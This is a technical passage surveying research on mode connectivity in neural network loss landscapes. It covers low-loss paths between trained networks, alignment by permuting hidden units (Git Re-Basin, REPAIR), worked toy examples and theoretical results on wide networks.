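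Width had a clearer effect in the other study. Garipov and colleagues varied the size of the fully connected layers in a small image classifier. They found that with larger layers, the highest loss on the curve was closer to the loss at its ends, and the curve was shorter relative to the straight line between them.

### Whether the 2018 searches were reliable

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues dispute both results in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025). They ran AutoNEB four times on ResNet-20 with its published settings, and the highest loss on each path was between 0.52 and 1.65, far above the published average of 0.032. Detours could explain some of the difference, but only if some pairs connect well, and none of these four did.

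Tian and colleagues object to Garipov and colleagues' method because its released code uses the same random seed by default, so two runs start from identical weights and end up close together. When Tian and colleagues changed the seed for one VGG-16 network, the method's path reached a loss above 1.15. This is a serious failure to replicate, but it doesn't show that the original experiments had the same fault. Garipov and colleagues state that their networks had different random starts and that they ran the curve experiments in TensorFlow, whereas the script with the fixed seed uses PyTorch.

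Tian and colleagues accept that the paths exist. Their method moves a network towards its destination a few layers at a time, generally from the input side to the output side. After each small move, it rescales the weights in each layer to restore their original variance, because averaging unrelated weights shrinks them. It then trains the network briefly to bring the loss back down. On CIFAR-10, the method connected at least ten pairs of ResNet-18 networks with a training loss below 0.1 throughout, and with more computation one path stayed below 0.006. It also worked on several newer architectures, including MobileNet, EfficientNet and a compact transformer. Steps along a path could jump over narrow barriers, so the researchers checked 50 points between each pair of consecutive steps for the transformer and found no barriers. The 2026 paper *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*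 used the method on networks that add numbers modulo 97 and reports a path with a training loss below 0.0015.

### Low-loss regions that intersect

*Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Fort and Jastrzebski, 2019) models the low-loss part of weight space as many intersecting high-dimensional pieces, called wedges. This model would explain why a path with a single bend can be enough to join two networks. If the networks lie on different wedges, the path can follow the first wedge to an intersection and continue along the second.

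The loss ½u²v² from the previous section is a small example of this. It is zero on both axes. The straight line from (2, 0) to (0, 2) passes through (1, 1), where the loss is 0.5, but the loss stays at zero on the path along the axes through the origin.

Intersections become easier to find in high dimensions. Two flat pieces of dimensions p and q in a space of n dimensions generally meet if p + q is at least n, and their intersection has dimension p + q − n. For example, two 990-dimensional pieces in a 1,000-dimensional space generally have a 980-dimensional intersection. Real low-loss regions are curved and limited in extent, so this calculation makes intersections plausible but doesn't guarantee them.

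If the picture is right, low-loss surfaces should join whole groups of networks as well as pairs. Fort and Jastrzebski found such surfaces experimentally. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021), Benton, Maddox and colleagues later connected many independently trained networks through multi-dimensional low-loss regions built from simplexes (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts).

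### How spare units open a path

Most proofs that such paths exist use spare hidden units. The loss

L = ½(1 − u₁v₁ − u₂v₂)²

belongs to a linear network with two hidden units, where u is a unit's incoming weight and v its outgoing weight. With only the first unit, the minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are disconnected. Any path between them must pass through u₁ = 0, where the loss is ½. If the second unit starts at (0, 0), a path of zero loss exists:

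1. Raise u₂ from 0 to 1. This has no effect because v₂ is 0.
2. Lower v₁ from 1 to 0 while raising v₂ from 0 to 1. The second unit takes over.
3. Move u₁ from 1 to −1, which has no effect because v₁ is now 0.
4. Lower v₁ from 0 to −1 while lowering v₂ from 1 to 0, so that the first unit takes over again.
5. Return u₂ to 0.

Draxler and colleagues described a similar exchange in a small nonlinear network, where two units can swap roles without an error only if a third unit fills one of those roles during the swap.

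The same idea can connect networks that have learned different functions. Suppose two one-hidden-layer networks each need only half of their hidden units. We can copy the units the second network needs into the unused half of the first, then gradually shift the output weights from one half to the other. During the shift, the output is a weighted average of the two networks' outputs. If the loss is convex in the output, as the usual losses are, the loss during the shift never exceeds the same weighted average of the two networks' losses.

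Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, extended this argument to deeper networks. They assumed dropout stability, which means that one can remove half the units in each layer and rescale the rest while raising the loss by at most ε. Two networks with this property are connected by a path on which the loss is at most ε above the higher of their two losses. This bound may be weak for networks that make full use of their units, since ε may then be large.

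Freeman and Bruna earlier proved a bound for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. According to Garipov and colleagues, the bound depends on the number of weights and the smoothness of the data, and doesn't readily extend to deeper networks. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek and colleagues (2021) started with the smallest network that can reach zero loss. They assumed that its zero-loss points are isolated and differ only in the order of their units. Adding one unit to each layer then joins these points into one connected set.

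Continuous symmetries can connect minima by curves even when a network has no spare units. In the one-unit example, multiplying u₁ by any positive number g and dividing v₁ by g leaves the output unchanged. Varying g continuously traces out all the minima with positive weights but can't reach those with negative weights. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) uses symmetries of this kind to count the connected components of the minima in linear networks and to derive explicit curves between minima. It also proves that skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, reduce the number of components.

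Curves of this kind pass only through networks that compute the same function, so they can't fully explain the paths found in 2018, which joined networks that made different errors. In Draxler and colleagues' ResNets and DenseNets, the sets of misclassified test images overlapped by at most 70%.

### Networks trained with different optimisers

In 2018, Gotmare and colleagues connected a reference VGG-16 to six variants trained in different ways. One variant used Adam, another used batches of 4,000 images instead of 100, and the rest changed the learning rate schedule, weight decay, starting weights or data augmentation. Each path had one bend, and validation accuracy along it stayed close to that of the two ends. Because all six paths meet at the reference, they connect all 21 pairs of the seven networks.

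In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether the solutions favoured by one optimiser form a connected set of their own. They compared AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, and Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. If AdamW converges under weight decay λ, no weight exceeds 1/λ in size. Muon limits how much any weight matrix can stretch a vector. For each optimiser, they studied all the zero-loss networks that satisfy its limit.

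In sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks, each of these sets is connected. For Muon, a width of 4P is enough, where P is the number of ways a single unit can divide the training examples into active and inactive ones. For 100 examples in general position in three dimensions, P is about 9,900, so 4P is about 40,000 hidden units. Whether the AdamW and Muon sets touch depends on the weight decay. When they don't, a zero-loss path still joins them at large width, but it passes through networks that satisfy neither limit.

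In very small networks, the zero-loss set can be disconnected. Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset in which inputs come in opposite pairs, a and −a, and no target is zero. The network has two ReLU units without biases. A unit that responds to a outputs zero for −a, so the two units can fit the data only if each handles one input from every pair. To switch from one input of a pair to the other, a unit must pass through a point where it responds to neither. At that point the remaining unit can fit only one of the two inputs, so the loss is above zero. Each way of dividing the pairs between the units therefore forms its own component of the zero-loss set.

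The researchers chose the data so that the division with the smallest maximum weight differed from the one with the smallest stretch. With suitable weight decay, the AdamW and Muon solutions then lie in different components, and the squared-error loss rises to at least ½ somewhere on any path between them. Two spare units would remove this barrier, because they could implement the second division before the output weights shifted to them.

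Their experiments with language models showed no such split. They trained GPT-2 models of about 30 million weights on five text datasets and compared pairs trained with the same optimiser. They aligned each pair by reordering and rotating parts of one model in ways that preserve its outputs, then measured the barrier in validation loss. Straight lines still had average barriers of 0.18 to 0.45. Adding a trained bend reduced them to between 0.01 and 0.06.

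Loss also stayed low along a path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, both larger, with about 50 million weights each. The validation loss was 3.51 at one end, 3.48 at the other, and at most 3.55 at the reported points in between. These paths lead to an aligned copy of the second model, so they don't show that the two original models are connected.

### Generative and contrastive models

Most of these experiments used classifiers. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) adapted the layer-by-layer method to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages, and to a small contrastive model, which learns to match images with captions. In the diffusion model, they moved layers in corresponding pairs, one from each end of the network, starting with the outermost pair. In the contrastive model, they alternated between the image and text parts.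 They also used Adam instead of SGD for the brief training after each move, because SGD often failed to bring the loss back down.

The table shows the highest training loss on their paths and on those found by AutoNEB.

| Model | AutoNEB | Layer-by-layer method |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Contrastive model | 6.69 | 0.09 |

The path for the diffusion model stopped a little short of its destination. On the straight line across the remaining gap, the loss peaked at 0.038, compared with 0.034 on the path. Yao and colleagues tested only one pair of each model, so it is unknown how often such paths exist. Low loss also didn't guarantee good images. The team generated 1,000 images at each of 41 points along the diffusion path, and by a standard measure, those from the middle were generally less similar to real images than those from the ends.

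### From connected minima to a single basin

One could argue from these results that SGD encounters only one basin. If a low-loss path joins every pair of trained networks, every run ends in the same connected region. Tian and colleagues conjecture that this holds for all networks trained with SGD, whatever their random seeds or training settings, though they note that no existing theory supports it.

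The experiments cover a small sample of network pairs, and whether two networks share a low-loss region depends on the loss cutoff. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the paths found in 2018 connect the networks at a loss of about 0.3. If the cutoff is 0.1, the networks are still below it but a typical path rises above it, so these paths don't show whether the networks share a region. Better searches can find paths with lower loss, as they did on CIFAR-10, so a failed search can't prove that two networks are disconnected.

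Even if the conjecture is true, the single connected region could contain many linear basins, as the ring of minima does. The conjecture also does not describe the route training takes. Path-finding methods are given both endpoints and either optimise the whole path or repeatedly pull the weights towards the destination, whereas SGD has no set destination. For ResNet-18, Tian and colleagues trained each endpoint for 30 epochs, but finding a path between two of them took the equivalent of at least 3,584 epochs. A run might drift along part of such a path, but the path's existence is not evidence that it does.

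The average of two networks can still perform badly when a low-loss curve connects them, because the average lies on the straight line between them. In the example with two hidden units, the path from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0) has zero loss throughout, but the average of its ends has every weight at zero and a loss of ½. For Garipov and colleagues' VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, test error stayed at or below 7.3% along the bent path, but it was 90% at the average, no better than guessing among ten classes.

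## Permutation symmetry and the single-basin conjecture

The average of two trained networks can be no better than guessing, partly because their hidden units come in different orders. Averaging combines the first unit of one network with the first unit of the other, even if the two respond to different features of the input. If the order of the units were the only obstacle, reordering one network's units to match the other's would remove the loss barrier between them, and the linear basins where separate runs end would be relabelled copies of a single basin.

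### One function in two basins

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. In matrix form, a permutation matrix P changes the incoming weights W₁, the biases b and the outgoing weights W₂ into PW₁, Pb and W₂Pᵀ.

The units in a layer of 512 can be ordered in 512! ways, or about 10^1166. Each layer can be reordered separately, so the counts multiply, and three such layers have roughly 10^3500 orderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives 10^35,160 orderings for VGG-16 and 10^55,109 for ResNet-50.

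Two hidden units are enough to show what this does to the loss landscape. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and take the network

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) = x.

Its hidden weights are (1, −1) and its output weights are also (1, −1). The swapped copy has hidden weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1), and computes the same function. A fraction a of the way along the line from the original to the copy, every weight is 1 − 2a times its original value, so the network computes (1 − 2a)²x. On the inputs 1 and −1, with x as the target, the mean squared error is

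L(a) = [1 − (1 − 2a)²]² = 16a²(1 − a)².

The error is 0 at both ends and 1 at the midpoint, where every weight is zero. The original and the copy are therefore in different linear basins, even though they compute the same function. No curved path of zero loss joins them either, because a unit can't change sides without raising the loss, as in Zhang and colleagues' two-unit network. Swapping the copy's units back makes its weights identical to the original's, which removes the barrier.

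Reordering hidden units can also connect separate pieces of the set of minima in linear networks. Suppose a network multiplies two square matrices, and the target matrix is invertible. At zero loss, the determinant of the first matrix can't be zero, so no zero-loss path leads from a positive determinant to a negative one. Swapping two hidden units swaps two rows of the first matrix, which reverses the sign of its determinant. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proves that for linear networks with invertible weights, any two minima become connected after a suitable reordering. These paths may be curved, so the theorem doesn't show that the minima share one linear basin.

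### The conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that most SGD solutions belong to a set whose members can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two of them. Their formal version says that for a given architecture there is a width h such that the following holds for every network at least that wide. There exist a set S of solutions and a rule Q that assigns an ordering to each of them, with

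B(P(θ₁, Q(θ₁)), θ₂) ≈ 0 for any θ₁ and θ₂ in S.

Here P applies an ordering to a network, and B is the loss barrier, measured above the weighted average of the endpoint losses. A network trained with SGD belongs to S with high probability.

Taken literally, the formula reorders only θ₁. They can't have intended this, because SGD is equally likely to find θ₂ with its units in any other order, and the two-unit example shows that no single ordering of θ₁ works for all of those orders. The informal version avoids the problem by reordering both networks. It gives each network a single ordering that has to work with every other network's, although Sharma and colleagues argue that the existing evidence supports only an ordering chosen separately for each pair.

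The conjecture covers only the minima that SGD is likely to reach in sufficiently wide networks. Entezari and colleagues call it bold, say that the barriers will "likely" vanish, and claim only that extensive experiments failed to refute it. They left out the continuous symmetry from the previous section, the rescaling of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. They argued that SGD tends to settle on one balanced scaling but doesn't prefer any ordering of the units.

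They first measured barriers between separately trained networks without reordering their units. The table gives these barriers in percentage points of training error. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The two shallow networks had 1,024 units or channels per layer.

| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1.7 | 31.7 | 48.6 | 79.7 |
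| Two convolutional layers | 1.6 | 10.0 | 31.0 | 48.6 |
| VGG-16 | 89.6 | 87.9 | 89.8 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 88.5 | 84.4 | 89.7 | 99.0 |

Harder datasets produced higher barriers in the shallow networks. In the deep ones, the network at the midpoint did about as badly as guessing, even on MNIST. Adding layers quickly raised the barrier. Adding width eventually lowered it in shallow networks but made no difference in VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

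Testing the conjecture directly would require searching through the orderings, and all but the smallest networks have too many to try them all. Entezari and colleagues therefore randomly reordered a single trained network to make a set of networks for which the conjecture is true by construction. They then compared the barriers between these networks with the barriers between separately trained ones. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two kinds of barrier changed in much the same way with width, depth and dataset.

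They also searched for good orderings with simulated annealing, which tries random changes and uses the training error of the averaged network to choose among them. It hardly reduced the barriers when run on five networks at once, but when run on two it removed the barrier on MNIST between fully connected networks with one hidden layer, whatever their width, and between some with two or four hidden layers. It found no useful ordering for separately trained VGG or ResNet networks. It also failed on the reordered copies of a single VGG or ResNet, where an ordering with no barrier certainly exists, so its failure on separately trained deep networks is no evidence against the conjecture.

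The resemblance between the two sets is weak evidence for the conjecture, as Ainsworth and colleagues pointed out. Two networks that had learned incompatible solutions could have the same barrier between them as two scrambled copies of one network. The comparison is especially uninformative for VGG and ResNet, because both kinds of barrier are about as high as they can get. Stronger evidence requires an ordering of the units that removes the barrier.

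### Finding an ordering

Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three ways to find such an ordering. One of them, activation matching, runs the training data through both networks and records the output of every hidden unit. Within each layer, it pairs one network's units with the other's to minimize the total squared difference between their outputs. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly, and each layer can be solved independently of the others.

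Weight matching uses no data. It looks for the ordering π of network B that minimises the squared distance

‖Θ_A − π(Θ_B)‖²,

where Θ_A and Θ_B are the two sets of weights. Reordering doesn't change the length of a weight vector, so this is the same as maximising the dot product of Θ_A and π(Θ_B). The difficulty is that reordering a layer moves both its incoming and its outgoing weights, so the best ordering for one layer depends on the orderings of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that with more than one hidden layer the joint problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They therefore approached it one layer at a time:

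1. Start with B's units in their existing order.
2. Choose a layer and keep the order of every other layer fixed. Score each pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B by adding the dot product of their incoming weights to the dot product of their outgoing weights.
3. Solve the assignment problem for the highest total score, and reorder that layer of B accordingly.
4. Do this for all the layers in random order, and repeat until nothing changes.

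In the two-unit example, the first unit of the original network has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1. Pairing it with the copy's first unit, whose weights are both −1, gives a score of −2, while pairing it with the copy's second unit gives a score of 2. The algorithm therefore swaps the copy's units, which reduces the distance between the networks from 4 to 0.

Weight matching needs repeated passes through the layers to work well. In an example from the same paper, two networks have identical first-layer weights, but one relies on its first hidden unit and the other on its second. An algorithm that makes a single pass from input to output leaves the units in their existing order, and the averaged network produces about half the correct output. Weight matching also considers the later weights, so it swaps the units, and the averaged network's output is almost exactly right. On ImageNet,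 limiting weight matching to one pass reduced the accuracy of the averaged ResNet-50 from 51% to about 7%.

Weight matching took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units and 33 seconds for ResNet-50. In a handful of tests, it exactly recovered a known random reordering within three or four passes. Simulated annealing had failed at this task on deep networks. The approximation from Singh and colleagues suggests why weight matching might also lower the barrier between different networks, even though it ignores the data, since the predicted barrier tends to shrink as the networks move closer together. However, that barrier also depends on how steep the loss is in the direction that separates the networks, which weight matching doesn't consider.

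The third method, based on a straight-through estimator, searches directly for the ordering with the lowest loss at the midpoint. Gradient descent needs small changes, which orderings don't allow, so the method keeps an adjustable set of weights as a guide. At each step, it finds the reordering of B closest to the guide, averages it with A, and computes the gradient of the loss there. It then updates the guide with this gradient as if the guide had not been rounded to an exact reordering. The method produced the lowest barriers of the three but took by far the most computation.

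None of these methods guarantees the best ordering. Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues (2022), in *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, replaced each ordering with a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1, so that gradient descent could adjust all the layers together. They also warned that minimising the loss only at the midpoint of the line can leave it higher elsewhere, and offered the option of minimising it at random points along the line instead.

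### Barriers before and after alignment

Ainsworth and colleagues trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, starting from different random weights. The loss rose substantially along the straight line between the trained networks' weights. All three methods reduced this barrier to zero, though activation matching did slightly worse than the other two. With those two, the test loss was convex along the line, and the averaged network had a lower test loss than either trained network.

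A fall in test loss doesn't mean that the training loss is flat. In one experiment, five MNIST networks were merged at once, using an extension that aligns each network to the average of the others. The merged network's test loss was 43% below the average of the five, but its training loss was 0.014 and its training accuracy 99.5%, compared with zero and 100% for each of the original networks. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) objects to this extension because the average it aligns to may not lie in any basin.

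On CIFAR-10, weight matching left a clear barrier between ResNet-20 networks of standard width. The barrier shrank as the networks got wider and eventually reached zero, which no one had shown before for separately trained ResNets. In the 2021 experiments, the barrier between unaligned ResNet-18 networks was 89.7 percentage points, but the two results aren't strictly comparable because the 2022 networks had a different architecture and used a different kind of normalisation.

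Alignment worked less well on ImageNet, where it reduced the loss barrier between two ResNet-50 networks by 67%. The averaged network classified 51.01% of test images correctly, compared with less than 1.4% without alignment. Ainsworth and colleagues expected wider networks to do better. They also stressed that a failed search can't refute the conjecture, because nobody can check every ordering of the neurons in a realistically wide network. The evidence for the conjecture therefore comes only from successful searches.

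They found no low-barrier orderings early in training, and the barriers after alignment fell gradually during training. They concluded that the weight space as a whole is not a single basin up to reordering. They also report a concurrent result by Benzing and colleagues, in which an ordering found at the end of training removed the barrier between the networks' random starting weights. This suggests that units matched at the end of training may already correspond at the start. It doesn't show that the starting weights share a linear basin, because their loss is still high.

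### Networks that no reordering connects

The conjecture would be false if it covered every minimum. In a counterexample from Ainsworth and colleagues, a network must decide whether a point in the square from −1 to 1 in each direction has x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU units, and both compute

f(x) = −relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂),

which is negative everywhere outside the target quarter. In network A, the first layer computes relu(−x₂) and passes x₁ on, in the form 1 − x₁, for the second layer to test. In network B, the first layer computes relu(x₁) and passes on x₂ instead.

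Each hidden layer has two orderings, so there are four ways to match the networks. With the units in their original order, averaging the networks cancels all the first-layer weights. The averaged network then outputs "no" for every input, which is wrong for a quarter of the square. Ainsworth and colleagues checked all four orderings and found that none connects the two networks linearly. Reordering can only move units within a layer, but these networks perform the same computations in different layers.

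Similar pairs can exist in much larger networks, such as ResNets where some layers leave their input unchanged. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed these weights by hand, so the weights don't contradict a conjecture about networks that SGD finds. But if the conjecture is true, SGD must favour solutions that perform the same computations in the same layers, and the researchers could not explain why it would.

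They also listed trained networks for which their methods failed:

- networks that were too narrow or in the first stages of training;
- VGG networks on MNIST;
- fully connected networks trained on MNIST with too low a learning rate under SGD, or too high a rate under Adam;
- ConvNeXt, an image classifier with few permutation symmetries because many of its filters each process a single channel.

Some of these failures may come from the search for permutations. The dependence on the learning rate is harder to attribute to the search, because it suggests that the training settings affect whether two runs can be aligned at all. It also fits the earlier finding that Adam at a high learning rate creates barriers even between networks with the same starting weights.

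### Why averaged networks lose variance

Deep networks often performed badly at the midpoint even after alignment. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, traced much of the problem to the variance of the hidden units. Consider two matched units in the first layer, with input sums X₁ and X₂ of equal variance V and correlation ρ. The corresponding unit in the averaged network receives (X₁ + X₂)/2, whose variance is

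V(1 + ρ)/2.

If the units match perfectly, ρ is 1 and the variance stays the same. Jordan and colleagues typically found a correlation of about 0.4 between matched units, which gives a variance of 0.7V, a reduction of 30%. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the reductions should compound with depth. If each of ten layers removed 30% of the remaining variance, about 3% would be left.

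Measurements supported this. In an averaged network with 35 fully connected layers, the variance was almost zero by the last layer. In VGG and ResNet-50, it fell more than tenfold. When the variance is this low, the last layers respond almost identically to every input, so the network can no longer distinguish between images.

REPAIR rescales and shifts each unit a fraction a of the way along the line, so that its mean and standard deviation satisfy

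mean(Xₐ) = (1 − a) mean(X₁) + a mean(X₂),

std(Xₐ) = (1 − a) std(X₁) + a std(X₂).

At the midpoint, a unit with a correlation of 0.4 needs its variation multiplied by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. A simple version of this correction computes the factor from the two original networks. It let Jordan and colleagues average fully connected MNIST networks of up to 27 layers and still get over 90% accuracy, compared with 6 layers without it. This wasn't enough for harder cases such as ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so they also developed a more exact version. It runs about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network, measures the statistics of its units, and folds the corrections into the weights.

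The table shows the test accuracy of averaged networks after alignment, with and without the more exact correction. BatchNorm and LayerNorm are two ways of normalising the activity of hidden units.

| Network and dataset | Alignment only | With REPAIR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8× width, BatchNorm, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8× width, LayerNorm, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
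| ResNet-18, ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, 2× width, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 95.5%, so the correction removed most of the barrier. On ImageNet, the remaining barriers were large, at 20.1 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 12.9 for the double-width version. In VGG networks of 11 to 19 layers on CIFAR-10, the barrier grew with depth before the correction but hardly changed with depth after it. Lost variance therefore seems to explain most of the effect of depth on the barrier between aligned networks.

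It also explains a contradiction between earlier results. In 2020, Singh and Jaggi aligned ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a method that is more flexible than reordering because it can match one unit to a mixture of several, but a barrier of 16 points remained. Ainsworth and colleagues later reached a barrier of zero on the same dataset with reordering alone. Their ResNets used LayerNorm, which recomputes its scale for every input and so partly restores lost variance. BatchNorm, the usual choice in ResNets, applies stored statistics after training, so the variance loss builds up from layer to layer. In the comparison by Jordan and colleagues, ResNet-20 was slightly less accurate with LayerNorm (92.4%) than with BatchNorm (93.6%).

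### Whether a corrected midpoint tests the original landscape

REPAIR changes the averaged weights, so the corrected networks generally don't lie on the straight line that defines a linear basin. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that some such correction appears necessary to get low barriers in networks of practical width without LayerNorm.

The correction has no effect at the ends of the line, so the corrected networks normally trace a curve from one network to the reordered copy of the other. Low loss along this curve is evidence of a curved connection. This evidence is still more informative than the trained bends of the previous section, because REPAIR uses only the statistics of hidden units, not the loss, and so can't search for a path around a region of high loss.

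The two-unit example shows that a corrected line can be misleading. Suppose we apply the correction between the original network and its swapped copy without aligning them first. A fraction a of the way along the line, the hidden units have |1 − 2a| times their original variation. Rescaling the hidden units and the output to their original variation makes the network compute x exactly, so the loss is zero everywhere except at the midpoint, where every weight is zero and there is nothing to rescale. The corrected loss is therefore zero on both sides of a boundary between two linear basins, where the corrected hidden weights jump from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). Aligned networks avoid this extreme case because their matched units are positively correlated, but low corrected loss still does not by itself show that two networks are in one linear basin.

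There is a good argument for allowing part of the correction in networks with BatchNorm. During training, BatchNorm normalises each unit with the current mini-batch's statistics, so SGD always descends a loss computed with up-to-date statistics, and the stored ones matter only after training. Recomputing the stored statistics for an averaged network brings the measurement closer to the loss surface used in training. Jordan and colleagues note that if BatchNorm follows every convolution, correcting only the convolution outputs is mathematically equivalent to recomputing the statistics.

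For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this limited correction gave a midpoint accuracy of 53.2% and a barrier of 23.4 points. Also correcting the residual blocks' outputs raised the accuracy to 56.5%, but training involves no such step. The 51.01% from Ainsworth and colleagues also relied on recomputed BatchNorm statistics. By this standard, separately trained ResNet-50 networks remain in different linear basins under the known orderings. The zero barrier between wide ResNet-20 networks with LayerNorm needed no correction, so it is much better evidence for the conjecture.

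### What theory says about wide networks

Entezari and colleagues proved a version of their conjecture for networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation. The network has d inputs and h ReLU units, and its weights come from uniform distributions. With high probability, for an input of length √d, some ordering makes the output of the interpolated network differ from the weighted average of the two networks' outputs by at most about

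h^(−1/(2d + 4)),

ignoring logarithmic factors. If the loss is convex in the output, a small difference here means a small barrier. The reason is that in a very wide layer, almost every unit has a near twin in the other network.

But the bound shrinks slowly as width grows. With one input the exponent is −1/6, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many units. With ten inputs it is −1/24, and halving the bound takes about 17 million times as many. A network that takes MNIST images has 784 inputs. The theorem explains why width should help, but it gives almost no information about networks of realistic size and doesn't cover training.

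*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) extends the idea of near twins beyond initialisation. It treats the units of a layer as random samples from a distribution of weight vectors. If two networks draw their units from the same distribution, the distance between matched units shrinks as the layers get wider. The paper uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, to work out how quickly this happens and to put an upper bound on the test error of the averaged network after reordering. The distance shrinks faster when the weight vectors vary in fewer dimensions, and in the paper's experiments the number of dimensions was related to how well linear connection worked.

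The main assumption is that the weight vectors of a layer's units are independent of one another. This holds at random initialisation and for wide two-layer networks trained with SGD. In a deep trained network, units can adapt to one another, so the paper proposes approximate independence as a more realistic starting point for future work. Matching also requires the two runs to arrive at similar distributions of units. Two networks that split the computation between their layers differently, as in the counterexample, would fail this condition at any width.

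Even in two-layer networks, more width doesn't always lower the barrier. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (2025), Zhan, Li and Wu studied ReLU networks that learn to imitate a fixed teacher network. They showed that as the learning network gets wider, the barrier after reordering neurons falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

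## How far the single-basin claim holds after alignment

A low barrier between every aligned pair of networks does not put them all in one convex region, because each pair may need a different ordering of the units. Take a network with two interchangeable hidden units, each with two weights. Let its loss be the average, over the two units, of the ring loss from the first section. Three trained networks have their units at these angles on the ring:

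| Network | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 180° |
| B | 60° | 240° |
| C | 120° | 300° |

The units of A and B are 60 degrees apart, as are those of B and C, so both pairs have a barrier of sin⁴(30°), or 0.0625. The units of A and C are 120 degrees apart, which gives a barrier of 0.5625. Swapping C's units lowers this barrier to 0.0625 but puts them 120 degrees from B's. With a tolerance of 0.1, each pair has an ordering that connects it, but no choice of one ordering per network connects all three pairs.

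By Sharma and colleagues' definitions, the three networks have weak linear connectivity but not strong. Strong connectivity always implies weak connectivity, because if each network has an ordering that works with all the others, applying B's ordering and then undoing A's aligns B with A. The researchers also define simultaneous weak connectivity for two sequences of networks, such as the checkpoints of two training runs. It holds if one ordering connects every checkpoint of the first run to the matching checkpoint of the second.

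### One ordering for a whole run

In 2024, Sharma and colleagues tested simultaneous connectivity on VGG-16 networks with LayerNorm, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. They found an ordering that aligned the finished networks, applied it to every checkpoint of one run, and measured the error barrier between each reordered checkpoint and the other run's checkpoint from the same point in training. Before alignment, the barrier between the finished networks was about 70 percentage points. With the ordering, the barrier was between 3 and 8 points throughout training, still above the 2-point tolerance that Frankle and colleagues used.

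The result also casts doubt on an earlier finding by Ainsworth and colleagues, who found no low-barrier orderings early in training. When Sharma and colleagues computed orderings from early checkpoints, weight matching likewise failed before about epoch 80. But the ordering from the end of training worked on those same checkpoints, so a good ordering existed and weight matching had failed to find it. Weight matching seems to depend on large weights that appear later in training, since deleting the smallest weights didn't affect it, while deleting weights at random made it worse. The barrier at the very start may be low partly because networks with a high error have less room to get worse.

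Sharma and colleagues branched new copies from both runs and trained them with different data orders. The ordering that aligned the original two runs also aligned the new copies if they branched after about epoch 5, when copies of a single network began to end in the same linear basin. An ordering therefore seems to match whole basins, not just the two networks it was found for.

Pruned networks are another case where the search missed a good alignment. The ordering found for two full networks aligned their heavily pruned versions better than weight matching did when applied to the pruned versions directly. After reordering, the second network also reached full accuracy with the first network's choice of which weights to keep, even when only about 7% remained.

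### Three networks and a star

To test strong connectivity, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, aligned A and B separately with C, and measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. If one ordering per network is enough, this barrier should be as low as when A and B are aligned directly. In both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the barrier fell as the networks got wider but stayed much higher than after direct alignment. The researchers conjecture that strong connectivity holds at much greater widths.

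The failure has two possible explanations. The three networks may be inconsistent, like those on the ring. Or C may match A almost equally well under many orderings, and an algorithm that doesn't use B may pick one that matches B poorly. Aligning all three networks together would help distinguish these explanations.

The results better fit a weaker claim, that the trained networks lie in a star domain. A star domain is a region with a centre that can be joined to any other point by a straight line inside the region, though lines between other points may leave it. The zero-loss axes of ½u²v², the example from the section on curved paths, form a star domain around the origin. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sonthalia and colleagues that identified star-shaped regions among trained networks. In the three-network test, C corresponds to the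 centre.

If any two networks can be connected by reordering the units of one, then any network can be the centre of a star, because all the others can be aligned with it. The star proposal therefore adds something only where ordinary pairs fail to connect but a specially chosen centre connects to all the others. It would not justify averaging the networks at the tips of the star.

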